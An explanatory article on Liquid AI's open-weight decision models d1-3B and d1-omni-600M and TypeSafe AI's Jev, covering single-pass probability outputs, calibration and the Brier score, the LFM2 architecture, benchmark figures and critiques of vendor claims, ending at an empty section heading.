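# Liquid AI's open-weight decision models d1-3B and d1-omni-600M

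## What a decision model does

Liquid AI, which builds small AI models for phones, laptops and other local hardware, released the weights of two decision models, d1-3B and d1-omni-600M, on 7 October 2026. The d1-3B model takes text and images, while d1-omni-600M, an early research version, takes text with either an image or a speech recording. Both are for developers who want software to make routine judgements, such as which team should handle a customer's message, without calling a remote service.

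A decision model is a neural network that returns a probability for each permitted answer and generates no text. The developer supplies a *state*, which is the material to judge (a message, a JSON record, an image, a recording), and one or more questions with their permitted answers. According to 박정환 (2026), in *Liquid AI, 엣지 기기에서 한 번의 순전파로 판단하는 결정 모델…*, an account on a Korean developers' forum, typical tasks include routing customer enquiries, recognising a hand shape in front of a camera and detecting harmful messages. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, adds filtering spam, suggesting labels and reordering search results. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, was the first model that a company sold under this description. TypeSafe AI calls the category "System One models".

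The two Liquid AI models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the network on their own machine. 杨 (2026), in *Liquid AI 发布 Open d1 系列*, calls them *open-source*, but that term usually requires a licence that permits any use by anyone, and this licence excludes commercial use by companies with yearly revenue of 10 million dollars or more. Stricter definitions of open-source AI also require the training code and information about the training data.

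Liquid AI's *News and Updates* lists the announcement as "Open d1: Edge decision models for text, vision, and audio". An *edge device* is hardware located where the data arises, such as a phone, laptop, robot or camera's own computer, rather than in a data centre. For a camera that inspects parts on a production line, sending every frame to a data centre takes time and bandwidth, and inspection stops if the connection fails. Local hardware has less memory and computing power, so whether a model is usable there depends largely on how much calculation each answer requires.

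### One pass instead of many

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training. d1-3B has 3.12 billion parameters and d1-omni-600M has 587 million. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the layers of the network. The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers, each layer combines and transforms those lists using its parameters, and the network then outputs raw scores.

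A chat model produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next, so a reply of forty tokens takes forty passes. Programs store intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so later passes take less computation than the first, but each pass still goes through every layer and cannot start until the previous one has finished. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) contrasts this sequential procedure with a parallel one that produces all outputs in a single query. A decision model needs only the first pass. The software reads the scores for the permitted answers and stops, and several questions about the same state can share the pass.

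How much this saves depends on what the chat model would have written. The single word "billing" takes a forward pass or two, a JSON object with field names and brackets takes dozens, and a written chain of reasoning before the verdict can take thousands. Each extra token also adds computation, which a chat model can use to work through a problem in steps. A decision model has only the fixed depth of its layers, so it is better suited to judgements a person could make at a glance than to calculations with several stages.

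A single pass also gives no explanation for its result, which Willison finds uncomfortable. When a decision model marks a message as spam, the developer gets a number but no indication of which features of the message produced it. A chat model can state its reasons, though they may be unreliable. Willison concludes that structured experiments matter even more with decision models than in ordinary language-model projects.

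d1-3B and d1-omni-600M differ in which tokens can influence which. d1-3B descends from a *decoder*, where each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a customer writes "Cancel my complaint", a decoder processes "Cancel" without access to "complaint", so its internal representation of "Cancel" is exactly the same as it would be in "Cancel my subscription". The network can combine the two words only once it reaches "complaint". d1-omni-600M descends from a *bidirectional encoder*, where each token can draw on the whole input, so "Cancel" gets a different representation in the two messages.

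Text generators are usually decoders because later tokens don't exist yet while the model is writing, and the stored results for earlier tokens stay valid when it adds a new one. A decision model has its entire input at the start, so it can be either an encoder or a decoder. With a decoder, the software reads the answer at a position after all the relevant input.

### From scores to probabilities

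Raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities. If the permitted answers have scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of answer i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Take a support ticket that reads "You charged me twice in March, please return one payment", and three teams that could receive it. With invented scores, the calculation runs as follows.

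| Team | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.786 |
| Technical support | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.175 |
| Account access | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.039 |
| Total | | 9.406 | 1.000 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Billing scores 1.5 higher than technical support, so it is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as probable, and adding ten to all three scores would not change this. If the message were a job application, softmax would still divide the full 100% among the three teams, because they are the only options. A developer who expects such messages has to add an option like "none of these".

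The ticket is an example of a *Choice* question, in which the model picks one option from a list. Jev introduced two other types, and the Liquid AI models use all three. A *Noul* question is a yes-or-no question. The developer writes a statement, such as "The customer asks for money back", and the model returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is true. Willison explains that the name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution of a single yes-or-no outcome. In a *Score* question, the model gives a position on a scale whose levels the developer describes in words. For urgency, the levels might be 0 (can wait), 1 (this week), 2 (today) and 3 (immediately). The result can fall between levels. If the probabilities of the four levels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, their weighted average is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7, a little below "today".

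### Calibration and the Brier score

Softmax guarantees that the numbers have the form of probabilities, but their accuracy depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probability and actual frequency. When a calibrated model gives answers at 80%, about 80% of them are right. This can't be checked on a single answer, so the usual test takes a large set of cases with known answers, groups the predictions into bins by stated probability, and compares that probability with the actual frequency in each bin. Here is an invented result for 1,000 messages and the statement "This message is spam".

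| Stated probability | Messages | Actually spam | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 58 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 52 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 61 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 158 | 0.79 |

The model's probabilities match the observed frequencies well in the first three rows. The last two rows show overconfidence, since only 79% of the messages the model rated at 0.9 were spam. Chance alone moves the frequency in a bin of 100 messages by around five points, so the two-point gap at 0.5 could easily be chance, but the eleven-point gap at 0.9, in a bin of 200, is far too large for that. Averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of messages, gives a calibration error of 3.5 percentage points. TrustList's *d1.2-ultra* (2026) relays Liquid AI's own figure of 0.8 points, over 22,505 questions, for d1.2-ultra, a later model that the company offers only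 through its own servers. Such an average can hide errors in opposite directions on different kinds of input, so developers still have reason to build this kind of table from their own messages.

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probabilities without grouping them into bins. For a yes-or-no question, it is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 when the statement is true and 0.64 when it is false. For a Choice question, the squared differences are summed over the options. If billing is the correct option for the support ticket above, the score is 0.214² + 0.175² + 0.039², or about 0.078.

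The score rewards honest probabilities, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose statements of a certain kind are true with frequency q, and a model states p for all of them. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. If q is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average score of 0.16, while stating either 1.0 or 0.6 gives 0.20. The squaring is essential because, if the score were the plain distance between p and y, stating 0.8 would give an average of 0.32 and stating 1.0 only 0.20. Training a model to minimize that distance would push it towards false certainty.

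The same formula shows why calibration is not enough by itself. In the table, 369 of the 1,000 messages are spam. A program that ignored the messages and stated 0.369 every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter, and its Brier score would be 0.233. The overconfident model in the table scores better, at 0.162, because separating likely spam from unlikely spam lowers its score by more than its calibration errors raise it.

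### Acting on a probability

Software eventually has to do something: delete the message or deliver it, stop the conveyor belt or let it run. The right cut-off depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let C_fp be the cost of a false alarm (acting when the statement is false) and C_fn the cost of a miss (failing to act when it is true), with correct decisions costing nothing. If the statement is true with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn, and rearranging gives

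p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

When both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose instead that a company loses 17 euros on average when its filter deletes a genuine customer message and 3 euros of staff time when spam gets through. The threshold is then 17/20, or 0.85. The filter should delete a message with a spam probability of 0.9, because deleting it costs 1.70 euros in expectation and delivering it costs 2.70. If the costs change, the company can move the threshold without changing the model, which it could not do if the model returned only the word "spam" instead of a probability.

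The rule can choose the wrong action if the probabilities are inaccurate. When the overconfident filter from the table gives a probability of 0.9, the actual rate is 0.79. Deleting those messages costs an average of 0.21 × 17, or 3.57 euros each, while delivering them costs 2.37. A program that follows the rule still deletes them, which costs 1.20 euros more per message than delivering them.

Many systems add a third option and pass doubtful cases to a person, a use that TrustList also describes for d1.2-ultra. If a person can settle a case without error for 1 euro, deletion has a lower expected cost than that only when the probability is above about 0.94, and delivery only when it is below 0.33. Cases between those two thresholds go to the person.

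### Valid, correct and calibrated answers

Descriptions of decision models often conflate three independent properties of an answer. An answer is valid if it has the required form, such as one of the listed teams or a number between 0 and 1. A decision model's answers are always valid because the software reads only the scores for the permitted answers. This is the basis for Almeida's statement that Jev never makes type errors, meaning that it never returns a value of the wrong kind. A chat model may return a misspelt team name, an apology or broken JSON, which the surrounding program has to catch.

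Almeida also writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that a decision model cannot invent an option, such as a fourth team. It can still choose a wrong option with high confidence, for example by sending the double-charged customer to technical support with a probability of 0.99. Accuracy depends on the model's training and the difficulty of the question, and measuring it requires comparing the model's answers with known correct ones.

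Calibration is a property of a set of answers, whereas validity and correctness are properties of each answer. A model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 95% of the time is accurate but badly calibrated. A wrong answer at 0.8 is not evidence against calibration, because one in five such answers should be wrong. Almeida describes calibration as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker requirement than the definition used here. A model that is right 60% of the time at 0.9 and 40% of the time at 0.6 would fit that description, but its probabilities would still put the decision on the wrong side of many thresholds.

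## 2023 to August 2026: Liquid AI's small models for local hardware

Former researchers from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory founded Liquid AI in 2023. According to VentureBeat's *Liquid AI wants to give smartphones small, fast AI that can see*, they wanted to move beyond the transformer, the network design behind most chat models. They had previously worked on AI for robots in Daniela Rus's group. In McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, a founder recalls that a handful of their artificial neurons could drive a car, while conventional networks had millions of parameters. The first Liquid Foundation Models (LFMs) followed in 2024, with 1.3, 3.1 and 40.3 billion parameters. Liquid AI emphasised their low memory use on long inputs in *Liquid Foundation Models*, but did not release the weights. It released the weights of the second generation, LFM2,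 on 10 July 2025, and advertised the models as the fastest and best-performing open-source small models in the world (Liquid AI, 2025).

Both d1 models inherit their layers from LFM2, so their speed on a phone or laptop comes in large part from decisions Liquid AI made for that generation.

### Short convolutions and a little attention

A transformer moves information between tokens by *attention*. Each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with the key of every token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In a decoder, each token draws on itself and every earlier token, so an input of L tokens needs L(L + 1)/2 comparisons in each attention layer. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 8 million for 4,000.

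Most LFM2 layers use a cheaper operation, the *gated short convolution*, which Liquid AI describes in its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). A learned linear map first turns each token's list of numbers into three lists of the same length, B, C and h. The layer multiplies B and h entry by entry to get y. The convolution then mixes each token t with the two tokens before it, separately for every entry:

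z(t) = w₀ · y(t) + w₁ · y(t − 1) + w₂ · y(t − 2)

Finally, the layer multiplies z by C, again entry by entry, and a second linear map produces the output. Training fixes the three weights w, but B and C depend on the token and act as gates. B controls how much a token contributes to the mixture, and C controls how much of the mixture goes into the output.

This example uses invented numbers to follow a single entry for a message that ends in "do not refund". For the three words, h is 1, 2 and 3, and B is 0.5, 1 and 1, so y is 0.5, 2 and 3. If the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture at "refund" is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.2. If C is 0.5 there, 1.1 goes to the second linear map. If B were 0 for "not", that word would contribute nothing to the entry, the mixture would be 1.6 and the result would be 0.8.

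The convolution combines three tokens at each position, regardless of input length. For 4,000 tokens, that makes about 12,000 combinations, compared with 8 million comparisons for attention. The difference in running time is much smaller because both kinds of layer also contain linear maps, and each is followed by a feed-forward block that transforms every token separately. This work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and it makes up most of the calculation on short inputs.

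Each convolution layer in LFM2-2.6B carries information forward by at most two tokens, so the model's 22 convolution layers could together carry it at most 44. To answer a question at the end of a page-long message, the model has to use words from much further back. Its other eight layers reach those words with *grouped-query attention*, in which 32 sets of queries share eight sets of keys and values.

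This also saves memory, because a program that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. In LFM2-2.6B, each token adds 8,192 numbers (8 layers × 8 sets × 64 numbers × 2), which take 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A full input of 32,768 tokens then needs 0.54 gigabytes. With attention in all 30 layers, it would need 2 gigabytes. Without the sharing as well, it would need 8 gigabytes, which is more than many phones have free.

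### A search on a phone and a laptop

Liquid AI chose this mixture by testing candidate designs on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and an AMD Ryzen HX 370 laptop processor. The engineers ran every candidate in the software they planned to ship, with the weights rounded to about four bits each. They recorded the time to the first output token, the speed of processing input and generating output, and the peak memory at input lengths of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. They also trained each candidate on the same reference dataset and scored its quality on more than 50 internal evaluations. They discarded designs that exceeded their limits on delay or memory, then looked among the rest for the *Pareto frontier*, the designs that no other candidate could beat on quality, delay or memory without being worse on another of the three.

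The candidates included *state-space models*, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token, and two designs from the founders' own line of research, Liquid-S4 and CfC. LFM2 uses none of them. In designs that already had a few attention layers, adding such components did not improve overall quality within the same limits and usually worsened the on-device measurements. LFM2 therefore keeps little of the liquid neural networks the company is named after, apart from gates that depend on the input. Its attention and feed-forward blocks are standard transformer parts.

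STAR, an earlier search method from the company, judged designs by how well they predicted text and how much memory their stored keys and values took. Neither reliably predicted task scores or speed on a device. Liquid AI found that measuring these directly mattered much more than the choice of search algorithm. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the evaluation suite is internal. For LFM3, the company extended the search to 14 combinations of hardware and software, according to its *Introducing LFM3* (2026).

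Liquid AI ran the published speed tests on a newer phone, the Galaxy S25, using its CPU and 4-bit weights for all models. The table gives speeds in tokens per second. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests whether a reply follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Model | Parameters | Reading 1,000 tokens | Reading 4,000 tokens | Writing after 4,000 tokens | MMLU | IFEval |
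|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6B | 143 | 116 | 30.0 | 64.42 | 79.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3.1B | 98 | 66 | 19.2 | 59.84 | 72.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 79 | 51 | 15.8 | 60.35 | 71.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | 72 | 63 | 17.9 | 58.35 | 76.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 57 | 35 | 11.4 | 72.25 | 85.62 |

Reading speed is the relevant measure for a decision model, which generates no text. LFM2-2.6B read a 1,000-token prompt 2.5 times as fast as Qwen3-4B. Part of that lead comes from its smaller size, and adjusting for parameter count reduces it to about 1.6 times. When the prompt grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, reading speed fell by 19% for LFM2-2.6B and 39% for Qwen3-4B, as expected given that LFM2 has few attention layers. However, Gemma-3-4B slowed by only 13%. The smaller Gemma-3-1B also read prompts faster than LFM2-1.2B on both the phone and the laptop, so the claim to be the world's fastest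 did not hold at every size.

Qwen3-4B was slower but scored higher on both tests in the table. On MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, it scored 52.31 against 25.96. Liquid AI produced these scores with its own test software, which it wrote because small models often fail to format answers as test programs require. VentureBeat's *MIT offshoot Liquid AI releases blueprint for enterprise-grade small model* likewise attributes many failures of models this size to formatting rather than weak reasoning. A decision model avoids this problem because its answers are always in a valid format.

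### Turning an image into tokens

Liquid AI makes a vision-language model by putting an image encoder and a *projector* in front of the text model, called the backbone. The encoder is SigLIP2, which Google trained to match pictures with their captions. It divides a picture into small squares, or *patches*, and produces a list of numbers for each. SigLIP2's NaFlex variant accepts pictures of different sizes in their original proportions. Many other image encoders accept only one size, so the software has to squash or pad a wide picture to fit.

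A picture of 512 × 512 pixels gives a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The projector uses an operation called PixelUnshuffle to join the lists of numbers for each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patches into one list four times as long, leaving 256 lists. A small neural network then converts each list to the length that the backbone uses for text tokens, 2,048 numbers in LFM2-VL-3B. The backbone processes the picture as 256 tokens alongside the words of the question. In Liquid AI's experiments, cutting the number of tokens to a quarter reduced accuracy only slightly.

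The software cuts larger pictures into two to ten tiles of 512 × 512 pixels and can add a small copy of the whole picture, so that the backbone gets the overall scene as well as the details. Ten tiles and the copy make 11 × 256, or 2,816 tokens. At the phone speeds in the table, LFM2-2.6B would take about two seconds to read 256 tokens and over 20 seconds to read 2,816, not counting the encoder's processing time. A developer who only needs to know whether a hand is in front of the camera can save most of that time by shrinking the picture first.

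Liquid AI trained these models in three stages. It first adjusted only the projector, while the encoder and the backbone stayed fixed. It then trained all the parts together, starting with text alone and quickly lowering the share of text to 30%. In the last stage, it trained the models on questions and answers about images. For LFM2-VL-3B, Liquid AI trained several versions on different data and averaged the weights of the best ones.

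### LFM2.5-2.6B

Liquid AI kept the LFM2 architecture for the LFM2.5 generation and extended the training. Its *Introducing LFM2.5* reports that the training text for the 1.2-billion-parameter models grew from 10 to 28 trillion tokens. LFM2.5-2.6B, a text model from August 2026, was trained on about 34 trillion. Its model card, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, lists 2.69 billion parameters, the same 22 convolution and eight attention layers as before, and a maximum input of 131,072 tokens, four times that of LFM2. Liquid AI also enlarged the vocabulary from 65,536 to 128,000 tokens to handle non-Latin scripts better.

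The company trained this model for agents, programs that complete tasks in several steps using tools. According to the release post, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, the team first trained the model on worked examples, then made specialist copies for areas such as mathematics, code and tool use. The main model then generated its own answers, and the specialist for each subject provided feedback on every token. In the last stage, the model was trained inside real agent software and received rewards for completed tasks.

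It scored 59.17 on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, while Qwen3.5-9B, which has almost four times as many parameters, scored 56.47. It was much weaker on factual knowledge, correctly answering 8% of a public set of questions from the AA-Omniscience test, compared with 21% for Qwen3.5-9B. Liquid AI advises against using it for knowledge-heavy tasks.

LFM2.5-2.6B always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so these scores are a poor guide to how well it would perform in a single pass. LFM2.5-VL-3B, which shares its pre-trained base but answers directly, scored 25.8 on IFBench. Differences in later training probably explain part of that gap.

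### LFM2.5-VL-3B

LFM2.5-VL-3B, also from August 2026, combines the text base of LFM2.5-2.6B with a 400-million-parameter SigLIP2 NaFlex encoder. It has 3.1 billion parameters and accepts up to 32,768 tokens. Its vision pre-training used four times as many tokens as that of the previous version, LFM2-VL-3B.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* reports that the model averages 69.4 on 28 image benchmarks, up from 57.2 for LFM2-VL-3B. Two thirds of that gain comes from three tests of locating buttons and other elements on a screen, on which the older model scored below 8. On the other 25, the average rose from 63.4 to 68.0. The score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, rose from 71.1 to 73.1, while the score for counting objects fell from 92.2 to 87.3.

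In the release post, LFM2.5-VL-3B also averages within a point of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4.7 billion parameters and averaged 70.1. That near tie is doubtful because Liquid AI's model card lists much higher scores for Qwen3.5-4B. On MMStar, a general test of image understanding, Qwen3.5-4B scores 59.3 in the post and 73.3 on the card, while LFM2.5-VL-3B scores 63.3 in both.

The model generates 228 tokens per second on an Apple M5 Max and 20 on a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone, and uses about 3 gigabytes of memory. For a decision model, the time to the first token is more informative than generation speed, because it mostly measures how long the model takes to read the entire input. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, LFM2.5-VL-3B took about 34 milliseconds to produce its first token for a five-frame video clip, while Google's Gemma models took around 200.

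Its text layers have the same shape as those of LFM2.5-2.6B and started from the same base, so Liquid AI could average the two sets of weights when it built d1-3B, as 杨 reports.

### LFM2.5-Encoder-350M

Liquid AI built d1-omni-600M from LFM2.5-Encoder-350M, which it released on 28 July 2026. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Encoders for Fast Long-Context Inference on CPU* (2026) explains how the team converted a decoder, LFM2.5-350M, instead of training an encoder from scratch. The team let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They also shifted the convolutions so that each one mixes a token with one neighbour on either side instead of the two tokens before it. In "Cancel my complaint", the convolution at "Cancel" now includes "my".

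The training task also had to change. A decoder learns by predicting the next token, which is pointless if the network already has that token in its input. Liquid AI therefore hid 30% of the tokens and trained the network to fill them in from the text on both sides, a method called *masked language modelling*. The first stage used passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and the second raised the limit to 8,192.

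To compare 14 encoders, Liquid AI trained each separately on 17 tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. Its own *LFM2.5-Encoder-350M* came fourth with an average score of 81.02, according to the model card. The three models above it scored 81.34 to 83.06 and have 395 million to 3.5 billion parameters. Scores varied by a point or more between training runs with different random seeds, so the order from second to fifth place is uncertain.

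On a CPU, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the encoder ran 3.3 times as fast as ModernBERT-base, a widely used encoder with less than half as many parameters. A reader pointed out under the release post that its CPU chart does not identify the processor. On an Apple graphics processor, ModernBERT-base was faster for short inputs.

An encoder of this kind returns a list of numbers for each token rather than an answer, so a developer has to add an output layer and train it for a particular task. For d1-omni-600M, Liquid AI added an output layer that answers Noul, Choice and Score questions.

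## September 2026 to 7 October: Jev, its open copies and the hosted d1

Noul, Choice and Score questions come from TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco start-up that announced Jev in a post dated 14 September 2026. According to *TypeSafe Jev* (Constantin, 2026), early access opened on 15 September, and the investment firm DCVC led a $40 million seed round the same day.

The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. He asks why models that have been good at conversation for years have automated so little. Part of his answer is that developers trained them for conversation. Training on human preferences rewards replies that people like to read. A program needs a value it can act on, so it has to extract one from the reply and check that the value is usable.

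The rest of his answer is about confidence. Suppose a model processes 1,000 invoices and gets 950 right. If it gives no sign of which answers are doubtful, a clerk has to check all 1,000 to find the 50 errors. If 45 of the errors are among the 100 answers with the lowest confidence, the clerk can check only those and accept five errors in the rest. Almeida makes an exception for tasks with an easy automatic check, such as mathematical proofs, where a chat model can keep trying until an answer passes, but there is no such check for routing a complaint.

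### Requests, speed and price

A request to Jev contains one state and a set of questions. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) gives a limit of 64,000 tokens for the whole request and 32,000 for the state plus the longest question. A Choice question can have up to 255 options. Jev accepted only text, and customers could not train it further on their own data.

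Jev answers all the questions in parallel, each without access to the other answers. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a recorded example in which a coding agent assigned to fix a login test was about to overwrite the main copy of a project's code. Jev gave a probability of 0.50 to asking a person first and 0.49 to blocking the command. It gave 0.91 to the statement that the command could overwrite other people's work, and 0.23 to the statement that the task required it. The request took 0.42 seconds and cost about 0.002 cents.

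The developer's code has to combine the answers, and multiplying them can give the wrong result. If Jev returns 0.6 for "the customer is angry" and 0.6 for "the customer wants a refund", the probability that both are true could be from 0.2 to 0.6. The product, 0.36, is correct only if anger and refund requests are unrelated. A developer who needs the probability that both are true can ask about both in a single question.

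TypeSafe AI charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. It reported response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for the most capable chat models. In one demonstration, Jev played the shooting game Doom from a text description of enemies, health and ammunition, choosing roughly ten actions a second for about $7 an hour. Almeida concedes that the company can't prove its price is unsubsidised. The company's staff ran most of the published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its servers are.

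Jevals measured a much smaller advantage. Jev's median response time was 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six chat models, so Jev was 1.1 to 5 times as fast. A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the chat models, so the cheapest chat model could cost less than Jev. Jev's advantage is largest over models that write out long reasoning.

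Jev's speed also depends on needing only one request. Willison describes jevchat, a program by Kyle Pena that turns Jev back into a chat model by repeatedly asking it for the next symbol in the reply, and calls the result terrible. At 0.45 seconds per request, a 200-character reply would take a minute and a half.

### What TypeSafe AI disclosed about the training

TypeSafe AI calls its training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" (RLCD) and says the goal is honest probabilities. According to Constantin, the company trains Jev entirely on synthetic data it generates itself. TypeSafe AI also announced a new architecture and a parallel sampler, but it published no model card or weights and did not explain how RLCD calculates rewards.

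In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward that only counted correct answers would push the model towards false certainty, whereas one based on the Brier score would favour probabilities that match how often the model is right. Judging by its name, RLCD would need a reward that does the latter, but TypeSafe AI has not revealed the formula.

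Even a suitable reward only calibrates a model for data like its training data. Suppose half the messages in a synthetic training set are spam, but only 5% of a company's real messages are. If the model is well calibrated on the training set, messages it gives a 0.9 probability of being spam have odds of 9 to 1 there. If spam and genuine messages otherwise look the same in both sets, the odds for the company's messages are 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47 to 1. That is a probability of 0.32, so the model's 0.9 would be badly overconfident.

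In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) points out that TypeSafe AI released no calibration curve for outsiders to check. Almeida writes that chat models tend to be overconfident and inconsistent when asked how confident they are. But an early outside comparison, Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), does not support a general advantage for Jev over chat models. Jev scored 83 for calibration, below the chat models GPT-5.6 Luna at 90 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 97.

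### The published evaluations

TypeSafe AI tested Jev, three OpenAI chat models (Sol, Terra and Luna) and three Anthropic chat models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) on four workflows, including customer service and invoice processing. Botmonster Tech reports these averages.

| Model | Agreement with reference answers | Cost per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 74.1% | $0.0836 | 23.3 s |
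| Opus 5 | 73.1% | $0.1761 | 37.8 s |
| Terra | 67.9% | $0.0304 | 10.1 s |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.8% | $0.1174 | 78.1 s |
| Jev | 67.8% | $0.0004 | 0.4 s |
| Luna | 66.8% | $0.0033 | 12.9 s |
| Haiku 4.5 | 53.6% | $0.0195 | 12.5 s |

The launch claims of 193.6 times the speed and 444.6 times lower cost come from these tests. They appear to compare Jev with two different models, because the table shows Jev as about 195 times as fast as Sonnet 5, the slowest model, and about 440 times cheaper than Opus 5, the most expensive. Luna is a more demanding comparison because it was cheap and scored only one point below Jev. Jev was about 32 times as fast as Luna and cost about an eighth as much.

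According to paddo, TypeSafe AI's staff wrote the workflows, and two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, supplied the reference answers. The first column of figures therefore measures agreement with those two models. If their answers were right in 90% of cases, a model that agreed with them in 67.8% could be right in as few as 57.8% (if it repeated all their mistakes) or as many as 77.8% (if it answered correctly whenever they were wrong). All six rival models come from the companies that made the reference models, so a tendency to answer alike may have raised their scores relative to Jev's.

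Jev did best on customer service, where it scored 76.0%, the second-highest of all the models. It did worst on invoice processing, with 61.8% against 79.1% for Sol. TypeSafe AI warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, all of which matter for invoices.

### Valid answers that are wrong

These figures also qualify the claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate. On average, its answers differed from the reference answers in about a third of cases, although all of them had a valid form.

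A joke program by Fatih Kadir Akın, which Willison describes, is a simple example. It uses Jev to choose how many spaces, from 0 to 10, to put in front of a text to reach a given length. Every answer has the right form, but finding the correct one requires counting characters and subtracting.

Developers can avoid such errors by leaving calculations to ordinary code. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a refund system in which Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for money back, while the program checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. Jev can still misread the customer's message.

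An outside test on real data gives some idea of how often Jev is right. Paddo runs a price-comparison product that had 9,081 doubtful matches between a shop's catalogue and competitors' listings, and nobody was going to review them all. For each pair, Paddo used a Noul question to ask whether the two listings were the same product in the same pack size. The program accepted matches scoring 0.8 or above, rejected those at 0.2 or below and left the rest for a person. The run took 13 minutes and cost 32 cents.

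Jev's answers confirmed 1,952 matches, rejected 4,443 and left 2,686 undecided. Paddo then read 50 of the results. All 20 rejections in the sample were right, and two of the 20 confirmations were debatable. Eight of the ten undecided pairs deserved a person's attention, and the other two should have been rejected.

That is a good result for 32 cents, but the sample is too small to establish a low error rate. Even if 14% of all rejections were wrong, or about 620 across the whole set, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in 20. Paddo also notes that 50 cases are too few to show whether Jev is right 85% of the time when it states 0.85, and does not let any other part of the product act on Jev's verdicts.

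### Old classifiers and new ones

Since the 1990s, email filters have used programs that return a probability for each category, and since 2018 many developers have adapted BERT, a bidirectional encoder from Google, to sort text. Critics therefore ask what Jev adds. Jevals acknowledges that Jev does *zero-shot classification*, which means sorting inputs into categories without training examples for the task.

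Its defenders point out that the categories are easy to change. A company that uses a trained classifier to sort messages into billing, technical support and account access needs labelled examples of each. If it opens a fourth department, it has to collect more examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with Jev it adds one line to the request. A trained classifier is still faster, according to Jevals, so it remains sensible for a company with stable categories and plenty of labelled data.

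TypeSafe AI makes a stronger claim about quality on its home page, where it labels BERT-type models "low intelligence". Benchmark Heaven's test offers some support. An open copy of Jev based on DeBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, scored 54 for intelligence, while Jev scored 90. However, SemIf, a copy based on the small open-weight language model Qwen3.5-4B, scored 86. Most of Jev's lead over the encoder may therefore come from the broad knowledge and reading ability of modern language models, which other developers can use too.

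A related objection is that developers could already get probabilities from an ordinary chat model. Paddo cites Sean Goedecke, who argues for *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. If the developer labels the options A, B and C and ends the prefilled text with "The answer is", the next token should be one of those letters. After a single forward pass, the software uses softmax to turn the three letters' scores into probabilities. This reproduces Jev's format, but the probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and the model may favour a letter because of its position in the list. Special training can reduce both problems, so Jev's originality depends largely on how well RLCD works, which TypeSafe AI has not documented.

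### Missing reasons and hidden bias

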